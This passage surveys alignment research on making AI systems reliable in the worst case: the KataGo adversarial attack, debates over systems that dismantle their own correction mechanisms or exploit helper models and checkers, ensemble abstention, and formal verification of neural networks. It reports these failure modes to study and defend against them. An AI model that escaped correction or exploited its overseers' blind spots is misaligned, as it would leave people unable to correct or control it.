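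A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. A reward function that only approximates what people want may be good enough for a weak system but disastrous for a sophisticated one that finds the places where the approximation is wrong. Training with such a reward function scales only if the function improves along with the system.

Christiano accepted that there might be no method that met all three standards. In that case he wanted researchers to understand exactly why, so that they could choose better problems and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. By February 2018 he considered the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present methods might prove impossible, if the facts about those systems also turned out to be unfavourable. He still saw several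 promising approaches and no convincing proof that any would fail.

### Reliable enough without a proof

Rohin Shah agreed that the three parts were good research directions, but doubted the standards. He imagined researchers trying for years to make a system demonstrably robust, without succeeding or finding a fundamental reason why they couldn't. Yet every system developers trained would be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, so much of the effort spent on guarantees would be wasted.

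Christiano proposed to aim for a method that was clearly sufficient and to lower the target only after finding a fundamental obstacle to meeting it. Shah objected because he thought people would mostly have to find such obstacles by conceptual reasoning, which he did not expect to work well on a question this complicated. He also could not explain how even solving all the problems then under study in adversarial training, verification and interpretability would produce a robust AI agent.

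*Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, reports a partial answer from Christiano. Even discovering that the problem is impossible to solve would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system, and strong evidence of danger would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one. This answers the case in which researchers find an obstacle, but not Shah's case, in which they find neither an obstacle nor a solution. In Shah's case, the value of the work would come from any failures it prevents along the way, and Shah accepted that the proposed methods would prevent some.

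A more optimistic view is that capable systems will avoid catastrophes by themselves. Shah had taken this view of corrigible agents in his comments on *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano's 2016 essay on the oracle.

The Go results are evidence against a broader form of this optimism, the view that robustness comes with capability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers helped develop the attack on KataGo. They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since playing the game well means resisting an opponent. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The attack still worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

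KataGo lost those games because it misjudged positions while still playing to win, so its failures were benign in Christiano's sense. The result shows that being far better than people at a task doesn't make a system hard to exploit. It provides little evidence about whether a capable system with the goal of helping people would cause a disaster on some unusual input. Wei Dai had raised the harder question of how developers would know that the system has that goal on every input.

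### Odd deviations under strong optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Christiano was too confident about what training produces. In his view, training for a target produces a system that mostly fits the target but has odd deviations, which he called "squiggles". In image classifiers, adversarial examples expose these deviations. Yudkowsky did not think any practical amount of extra computing power would remove them.

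He expected the deviations to matter more as systems became more powerful. A system that searches hard for ways to achieve a goal produces plans and situations that are very unusual compared with random ones. It is therefore likely to reach cases where the trained behaviour departs from the intended behaviour, even if no outside attacker is looking for them.

Christiano replied that developers would keep retraining on the unusual inputs that the system itself generated, as in any low-stakes setting. He worried about a small number of errors that prevent recovery, such as a system dismantling whatever was supposed to correct it. To prevent those errors, developers need a model that stays well away from irreversible harm on every input. Many models might do that, since it doesn't require reproducing a complicated target exactly. Christiano hoped that leaving such a margin wouldn't make the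 task much harder for the model, and that developers could find a way to train for it.

Another participant questioned whether avoiding catastrophe was separable from the rest of the work. If people use AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, they can divide the job into many small decisions and tolerate a few random mistakes. But a flaw in the system's understanding of the world would cause many small mistakes of the same kind, which they couldn't tolerate.

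Yudkowsky also doubted that the safe behaviour was simple for a model to learn, because he thought deferring to people was unnatural for a highly intelligent system. He compared it to believing that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) while remaining good at everything else. Such a mind might be possible, but almost everything else it learned would conflict with the false belief. Christiano asked how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task. His wide margin is practical if the model only has to be slightly larger. If Yudkowsky was right about deference, it might have to be enormously larger, or training might never find such a model.

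In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky described a related problem, "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily check whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, is much harder. A team that cares only about X can train for X directly, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought these difficulties could easily add two years to a project, a delay directly relevant to Christiano's demand for competitive methods.

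Christiano answered that a smarter overseer with access to the system's reasoning would detect when an action served a hidden purpose. Methods for improving worst-case performance would then find the situations in which the system was likely to act badly, or prove that there were none. He called both problems hard, but saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism about either.

The evidence since then supports Yudkowsky on the narrower question of exact conformity. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* found in 2023 that leading image classifiers were still vulnerable after almost a decade of work on defences, and that no system doing a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. Christiano's wide margin is a different and easier target, and image classifiers don't test it, because a system can misread many images without trying to escape correction.

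### Later divisions of the problem

Other researchers divided alignment differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates learning a reward function from users' feedback from training a system to maximise it. Reliability belongs to the second task, since a system can earn high rewards throughout training and still fail later. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) gave reliability a more prominent place by judging each proposal on both outer alignment (whether the training objective is what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). Inner alignment is close to the part of Christiano's reliability problem that concerns malign failures. Hubinger also divided competitiveness into the cost of training a system and the performance of the finished system.

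### Tolerating faults

FAR.AI proposed a different response in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many alignment methods use helper models to score, train or check the main system. If every helper can be fooled, developers could try to make the helpers robust or design methods that still work when some helpers fail. FAR.AI preferred the second approach, called fault tolerance, because a great deal of research on robustness had made only modest progress, while few people were working on fault tolerance.

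FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. These estimates are subjective, and FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard for "solved", requiring only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could always trick into handing over 10% more in a trade would still meet that standard.

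How much fault tolerance a method needs depends on the risk that the main system will exploit its helpers. FAR.AI rated this risk as high when a helper's scores are the training signal and low to medium when the system only imitates human examples, but such a system reaches at best about human ability. It rated the risk for amplification that starts from imitation between these two. Copies of a model that work together have an incentive to avoid asking one another questions that would cause errors, but one bad answer could still spread through the group.

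A fault-tolerant system can use helpers that sometimes fail, but it answers Christiano's original worry only if some other part of the system catches a malign failure before the harm becomes irreversible. One reader of *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* suggested that a data centre full of AI agents, 99.9% of them aligned, could be managed much like an institution staffed by imperfect people, with some agents checking others. Three checkers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would all miss only one in a million if their errors were independent, but still one in a hundred if they were copies with the same blind spot.

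## 2017 to 2018: Agreement among many models, and why it was dropped

In February 2017, Christiano listed three methods that he thought might make AI systems reliable and still be competitive and scalable. One was adversarial training. Another was "learning the right model", which meant building a model whose structure matches the process that generates its data. Such a match gives good reason to expect the model to behave sensibly on unfamiliar inputs, but he later called this method a long shot. The third was ensembling and consensus, in which a system consults many models and answers only if they agree. He removed this method from the list a year later.

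Consensus was attractive because, unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require someone to find a dangerous input before the system encounters it in use. The system can detect that its models disagree about an unforeseen input and decline to act.

### Answering only when every model agrees

Suppose engineers have a set of models that all fit the training data, and at least one of them is right on every input, though nobody knows which. If all the models give the same answer to a new input, that answer is right, because the correct model gave it. If they differ, the system abstains, perhaps by refusing to answer or asking a person. This argument holds however rare or strange the input is, so it gives a worst-case guarantee.

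As an example, let each input be a pair of numbers, with their sum as the label. In the training data the two numbers happen always to be equal, so the examples are (1, 1) with label 2, (2, 2) with label 4, and so on. The models are linear rules, which multiply the first number by a weight a, multiply the second by a weight b, and add the results. Every rule with a + b = 2 fits the data perfectly. For a new input (x, y), such a rule gives

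ax + (2 − a)y = 2y + a(x − y)

If x and y are equal, the last term is zero whatever a is, so every rule gives 6 for (3, 3). For (3, 0) the answer is 3a. The true rule has a = 1 and gives 3, but a = 2 gives 6 and a = 0 gives 0, so the system abstains. Ordinary training would produce just one of these rules, depending on where it started, and the resulting system would answer (3, 0) without abstaining, just as it would (3, 3).

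Now suppose the label is the sum or 5, whichever is smaller. The examples (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same labels as before. If the system has trained only on those two, all the linear rules that fit them still predict 6 for (3, 3), but the correct label is 5. Because no linear rule is right on every input, their agreement no longer guarantees that the answer is correct.

### Unanimous prediction

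Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, turned the principle into a working system that translates questions into database queries. It treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols, and assumes that each word always contributes the same symbols. Suppose the training examples include the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the words of the first question from those of the second and adding those of the third gives "area of Ohio". The same arithmetic on the three queries gives the symbols in the query for "area of Ohio", even though the training examples don't show which word contributes which symbol.

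In the simplest version, the system can answer exactly the questions it can build by adding and subtracting multiples of its training questions. In the example with pairs of numbers, these are the pairs whose numbers are equal.

Khani and colleagues proved that every answer the system gives is correct, provided that the true mapping from words to symbols is among the candidates and the training labels are right. The proof does not assume that new questions resemble the training questions, so even an adversary who chooses the questions cannot make the system give a wrong answer, though they can make it abstain more often. No other method could safely answer more questions with the same candidates and data, because whenever the system abstains, at least two candidates disagree and either could be the true one. One extension also tolerates a limited number of wrong labels, but it abstains more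 often.

Infinitely many mappings may fit the data, so the system can't run them all, but it only needs two. During training, it finds one mapping that fits and picks a second at random from a small region of fitting mappings around the first. If the two agree on a new question, then with probability 1 all the other fitting mappings agree too. A second mapping could agree with the first on a question where others differ, but the probability of picking such a mapping at random is zero.

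The system made no mistakes on artificial data, and with enough training examples it answered everything. The researchers compared it with an ordinary least-squares fit that abstained whenever its outputs were too far from whole numbers. The ordinary fit made mistakes on some selections of training examples, however strictly they set its threshold for abstaining.

They also tested the system on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions (about 165), all correct, and abstained on the other 41% (about 115). The best conventional system at the time scored 91.1%, which would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones on the same number of questions. Khani and colleagues warned, though, that the two results weren't quite comparable.

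Real questions don't exactly satisfy the system's assumptions, so the proof doesn't cover GeoQuery and the perfect score is only an experimental result. With no mistakes in 165 answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.8% on the error rate. That bound is good for a geography database but far too high to rule out catastrophes.

Abstentions also help the system learn, because they show which labels it lacks. When Khani and colleagues requested labels only for questions the system could not already answer, it needed half as many labelled examples to do equally well.

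### One system in place of many

Training and running a thousand separate neural networks takes about a thousand times as much compute as training and running one. Christiano wanted the overhead of alignment to shrink toward zero as a share of the total, so he thought a competitive version would probably need an implicit ensemble, a single system that represents many models consistent with the data and lets engineers check whether they agree without running each one.

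The two mappings in Khani's system do this for infinitely many. The method requires the set of fitting mappings to be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two mappings that fit the data also fits it. Neural networks lack this property. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, but a network with the average of their parameters will usually compute something else.

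Christiano's example of an implicit ensemble was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. The distribution starts as a prior (a judgment of which values are plausible before seeing any data) and shifts towards values that fit the training examples. Each input then produces a distribution of outputs. In the example with pairs of numbers, suppose that after training every value of a between 0 and 2 is equally probable. The network then puts all its probability on 6 for the input (3, 3), but spreads it evenly from 0 to 6 for (3, 0). The system can treat that spread as a reason to abstain.

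Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for large networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell described Bayesian networks as the best available way to estimate uncertainty, but said they needed a lot of computation and significant changes to training. They proposed deep ensembles, in which engineers train the same kind of network several times and average the outputs. Wilson and Izmailov later treated deep ensembles as a way of approximating the Bayesian approach, in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021).

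Even an exact distribution would not enforce unanimity. Under the unanimity rule, one model that disagrees is enough to stop the system, but a model with very low probability hardly affects an average. Engineers usually approximate the distribution by sampling networks from it, and the sample can miss every network that disagrees. If the networks that predict a disaster hold one ten-thousandth of the probability, a sample of 100 networks has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

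### The list of February 2018

Christiano's revised list, published on 1 February 2018, kept adversarial training and added verification and transparency. Verification aims to prove that no input in a given set makes a system misbehave, and transparency covers methods for understanding what a model computes internally. The list dropped "learning the right model" and implicit ensembles. Christiano still thought there might be useful techniques like implicit ensembles, but wrote that he had become too pessimistic about them to keep them on the list, and did not explain why. He later added a note to the 2017 list saying that the new one replaced it.

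Christiano seems to have kept the new list. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was optimistic about using the same three methods to get a trained model to pursue the intended goal.

### Why he may have dropped it

Christiano did not say why he dropped the approach, so any explanation is conjecture. There are four likely reasons: the set may contain no correct model, the models may share errors, the system may abstain too often, and consulting many models may take too much computation. He already expected frequent abstention in 2017, and he wanted implicit ensembles because of the computation required, so these two difficulties explain his change of mind only if he had come to think them harder to overcome.

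The most serious problem in principle is that the set may not contain a correct model, which the guarantee requires. Khani and colleagues could assume a simple form for the true mapping, but nobody can write down a comparable family of models for a system that runs a company and show that one of them behaves well on every input. Adding more kinds of model makes the set more likely to include a correct one, but it also adds models that disagree, so the system abstains more often.

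In practice, when the correct model is missing, the models tend to share errors. In the story of the tank classifier that learned to recognise the weather, a hundred networks trained on the same photographs might all have done the same, because the weather was the easiest pattern to find. They would then agree on the wrong answer for a Soviet tank under clouds. A Bayesian network is no safer if its prior favours the same easy pattern. Agreement can also hide uncertainty that all the models share. *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If engineers train networks to bet on it, every network will bet on heads, even though tails is almost as likely.

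By 2018 there was already some evidence that networks shared weaknesses, since adversarial examples built for one network could fool others. Goodfellow's average of twelve networks had also failed on most of the examples designed against it. But those networks may have been wrong in different ways, in which case a system that required unanimity would have abstained.

Christiano's standard seems to permit abstention, since it lets a system avoid catastrophe by declining a task. But a system that declines 41% of its work is hardly competitive, and declining isn't always safe. For example, if the controller of an electricity grid does nothing when two power lines fail, that may cause a catastrophe.

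The models could vote only on whether an action is catastrophic, since they might agree on that even when they disagree about which action is best. But some models that fit the data will predict harm in every situation unlike those in training. If one model's prediction of harm is enough to block an action, these models will block every action in an unfamiliar situation.

If the system asks a person whenever its models disagree, each answer rules out some models and the questions eventually stop, but this can take a very long time. With a million candidate rules, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes, as in Christiano's hardening scheme. Requiring unanimity prevents mistakes, but each question may eliminate only one rule, so the learner may need 999,999 questions.

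In 2021 researchers discussed this problem in detail under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a system that imitates a person and asks for help when plausible models of that person disagree. If one plausible model gives an action a 90% probability and another gives it 70%, the system can use 70%. It does the same for every action and assigns the leftover probability to asking for help. The researchers proved that an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help quickly become rarer. The proof assumes that the candidate models include a correct model of the person.

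One participant pointed out that the number of questions could grow in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the correct model, which might be astronomically small. Another suggested letting the system answer when one option leads by more than the malign models could account for. If the malign models together have a prior probability of at most ε and the correct model has at least δ, the system would need roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about a hundred when ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%. But the first participant thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless.

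An efficient learner probably runs one model most of the time, and the participant estimated that consulting enough models would multiply the computation needed to run it by about the same ratio, ε/δ. Defenders of consensus replied that finding the single best model already requires weighing all the others, so consulting several should take no more computation. That is true of an idealised Bayesian calculation, but gradient descent finds one network without weighing the alternatives. The participant also worried that all the aligned systems might stop to ask at the same moment, while unaligned ones carried on.

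This discussion took place three years after Christiano revised his list, so it shows that the difficulties were real but not that they were his reasons. He probably made the change mainly because there may be no correct model among the many and because models share errors. Unlike the extra computation, these problems would remain even if someone found a perfect way to compress many networks into one. Abstention would remain too, but Christiano already expected it when he put consensus on the list.

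Later experiments did not strengthen the case for ensembles as a way to get guarantees. Ensembles improve accuracy and estimates of uncertainty, but a single larger network can usually match them, even on images unlike those in training. The same was true of ensembles that mixed different designs, and of implicit ensembles such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If disagreement among members exposed errors that a single network cannot detect, ensembles should have kept an advantage on unfamiliar images.

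## 2017 to 2021: Proving that a network has no bad input

Verification aims to prove that no input in a given set makes a system violate its specification, a precise statement of a property the system must have. Such a proof would rule out the stronger attacks that Mądry and colleagues could not exclude.

Most of the networks that researchers have verified alternate between two operations. Linear steps multiply values by weights and add them up. Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If someone knew which ReLUs were active, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and finding its largest output would be easy. The problem is hard because different inputs activate different ReLUs.

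### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

output = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

One way is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and the output is x₂ − x₁, again at most 0.2. So the true maximum is 0.2 and the limit of 0.3 holds.

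A quicker way is to pass intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU gives something between 0 and 0.2. The second ReLU has the same range, so their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.3. An interval records only the range of each value, so the calculation allows both terms to reach 0.2 at once, even though one of them is always zero.

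Both methods are sound, meaning whatever they prove is true. Case splitting is also complete, meaning it settles every question given enough time. Intervals are incomplete, so they can fail to prove a limit that the network does stay within.

### Exact solving

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, the same number that ruled out Christiano's exhaustive search for catastrophes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

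Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, tries to avoid most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, and searches for an input that violates the property:

1. Represent each ReLU by two variables, its value before and after the operation.
2. Start from values that may break some of the constraints, including the relation between the two variables of a ReLU, and repair the violations one at a time.
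3. Along the way, tighten the range of each variable. If the range of a ReLU's input lies entirely above or below zero, its state is settled.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.

The search ends with a violating input or a proof that none exists. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened ranges settled all the others.

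They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers about the aircraft and another one nearby, such as their speeds and the distance between them. The network then recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or indicates that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Earlier work on certifying the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a wrong recommendation between the simulated cases.

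For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. On eight simple test problems, the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

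These proofs have a small gap because Reluplex rounds its numbers, as ordinary software does. Exact arithmetic would have been too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Bounds passed through the layers

Splitting cases is too slow for large networks, so other researchers looked for better bounds than plain intervals. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed each ReLU between straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

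relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so relu(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. If d = x₁ − x₂, the first ReLU is at most 0.5d + 0.1 and the second is at most −0.5d + 0.1. Adding these bounds cancels d and leaves 0.2, which proves the limit of 0.3 without any splitting. This works where intervals fail because the linear bounds preserve how both terms depend on d. The bound happens to be exact here, but usually the line lies above the true function, and in a deep network the excess can accumulate from layer to layer.

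Finding the worst output that these lines permit is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that is easy in theory but takes too long to solve for every image. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a guaranteed bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed how to compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, which is similar to the calculation that gradient descent already performs.

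Computing the bound takes little compute, so developers can train on it. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change that an attack has found, but the true worst loss may be higher. Training on the bound minimises a number that the true worst loss cannot exceed. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could cause more than 35% error. Wong and Kolter reduced the provable error to 5.8% with a deeper network. On networks with one hidden layer, their method also gave a lower provable error than the earlier method, but a higher error on unaltered images.

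The calculation can also run while the network is in use. If it shows that no allowed change to a new image would alter the label, the image can't be an adversarial version of one that the network labels differently. Wong and Kolter could therefore flag every adversarial example within the limit, but would also flag some harmless images.

Plain intervals are more useful than the small example suggests. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds are often loose on an ordinary network, but that the right training adapts the network so that they become tight. Their results beat those of more sophisticated methods. The opposite strategy is to improve the proof without changing the network. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan,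 Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proposed a tighter bound that gave meaningful guarantees even for networks trained without it.

The small network also shows why training for tight bounds can reduce accuracy. If training shrinks the output to three quarters of its size, the interval bound falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the proof succeeds, but the network also responds only three quarters as strongly to real differences between inputs.

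Recent figures suggest that this drawback is still large. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six image classifiers trained with state-of-the-art methods of this type. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. A change of 2/255 moves each pixel value by at most 2 of its 255 steps.

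| Images | Largest change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
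| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR10 network was 95.2% accurate in 2017. Its design was different, so the comparison is rough, but guarantees seem to lower ordinary accuracy by about 10 to 12 percentage points at 2/255 and by nearly 40 at 8/255. The proofs are another bottleneck. The verifier ran out of time on so many images that the wide network's true accuracy under the worst allowed change at 2/255 could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

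### Randomised smoothing

A third kind of proof does not depend on the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and that no bound-based method had worked on full-size images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. Others had already proved guarantees for this procedure, and Cohen and colleagues found the strongest possible one.

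Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed label stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. If σ is 0.5, the radius R is about 0.64 when p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, and about 1.16 when they are 99% and 1%.

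The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The worst possible network has a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the direction of the move, so that the move carries as many copies as possible across it. For that network, the share of copies with the original label falls from p₁ to

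Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − |δ|/σ)

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹ and |δ| is the size of the change. This share stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which is R in the case of two labels. Since the worst network could be the real one, nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies of an input, and the underlying network can remain as easy to fool as before. Random noise can therefore protect against adversarial examples, even though Szegedy and colleagues had found networks that withstood noise but failed under much smaller chosen changes.

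Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. By the rule of three, p₁ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is only about 2.0.

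More noise allows a larger radius but destroys detail that the network needs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. For changes of size 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

### Knowing what to prove

Christiano thought verification faced two main problems. One was complexity, since large networks are hard to analyse. He considered this serious but not clearly hopeless, because developers can train a system to be easy to verify and can choose a property that it satisfies with room to spare. In the small network, for example, intervals can't prove a limit of 0.3 but immediately prove 0.5.

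The other problem was specifying what to prove. It is easy to write a formula requiring an image classifier's label to stay the same when the pixels change slightly, but there is no comparable formula for "never does anything catastrophic". A proof about an AI system acting in the world would also need a mathematical model of that world, which later work on formal guarantees tries to supply.

A specification can be wrong even for a system as small as ACAS Xu, which has only five possible recommendations. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

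Christiano offered three ways around the problem. The first is to use the overseer's judgment as the specification. A proof can't refer to a person, so developers would have to build a model of the overseer, and that model might be unreliable. But the model would never have to run while the system is in use, so it could be much slower than the system. Developers could then use a slow, reliable model and verification to produce a fast system that is also reliable.

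The second uses amplification to extend trust from weaker systems to stronger ones. If developers trust a model of one person's reasoning, they can also trust a model of a stronger overseer made up of many copies working together. They can use that overseer as the specification for the next system, build a still stronger overseer from that system once it is verified, and repeat the process. They still need a trustworthy model to begin with. Christiano hoped to get one by limiting the first step to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

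The third is to verify without a specification, and it depends on the relation between attacks and proofs. An attacker needs only one bad input. The simplest proof that none exists checks every input, which makes it exponentially long. Practical methods shorten the proof by giving an imaginary attacker more freedom than a real one has. In the small network, intervals let this attacker set each ReLU to anything between 0 and 0.2. Setting both to 0.2 gives 0.4, although no real input does this. Wong and Kolter's lines give the attacker less freedom, so it can reach at most 0.2. Since this attacker can't exceed 0.3, no real input can, and the certificate consists of two inequalities and their sum. This is the same duality that let Wong and Kolter compute their bounds efficiently.

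Christiano suggested replacing the formula that ordinarily defines a successful attack with a judge that recognises catastrophes. The judge would also assess the impossible situations that an attacker with extra freedom could propose. Developers would then train an attacker to find situations that the judge classifies as catastrophic. If the attacker failed, they would have a kind of statistical evidence instead of a conventional proof. The approach resembles relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can describe an input without constructing it. It also has the same weakness as loose bounds, because an attacker with too much freedom will find "failures" that no real input could cause, like the output of 0.4.

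Christiano found none of the three satisfactory by itself. He expected that solving the two problems would produce partial methods that developers would have to combine with others.

Rohin Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, while consulting an overseer is very expensive. Developers would somehow have to extend a limited number of judgments to every possible input. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the system, verification should take somewhat more computation too. Shah said he was more worried about the number of queries. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and he expected the gap to widen as the environment becomes more complex.

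Christiano answered that this depends on the property. Verification might add little to the cost of training if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard enough to take up almost all of the model's capacity. A property is easy to satisfy in this sense if a random model has it, or if every model has a close neighbour that does. Shah agreed that his concern did not always apply and so was not a clear obstruction.

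The results on images show that a property can be easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with a task. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but making a useful classifier robust has greatly reduced its accuracy. Christiano's condition about close neighbours is therefore the important one, and robust image classifiers don't seem to meet it. Avoiding malign failure may be different, because a system can avoid it by declining a task, but nobody has a specification to test this with.

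### Verification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition tracks verifiers' progress on properties that people can specify. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 by solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violating input in 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines bounds like Wong and Kolter's with case splitting. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 solved.

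The high score is weak evidence about verification in general, because the proposers choose problems that fit the tools and the time limits. A deliberately simple entry, which tries one standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46%. The largest network listed has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and in some of those the attacker can change just one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two image transformers that their designers cut to two and three layers because of this difficulty. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters and is about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10.

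Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a violating input. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers usually find out only when another tool produces a valid violating input. Some problems therefore have known answers, including some with violations planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs, so that nobody has to trust the software that found them.

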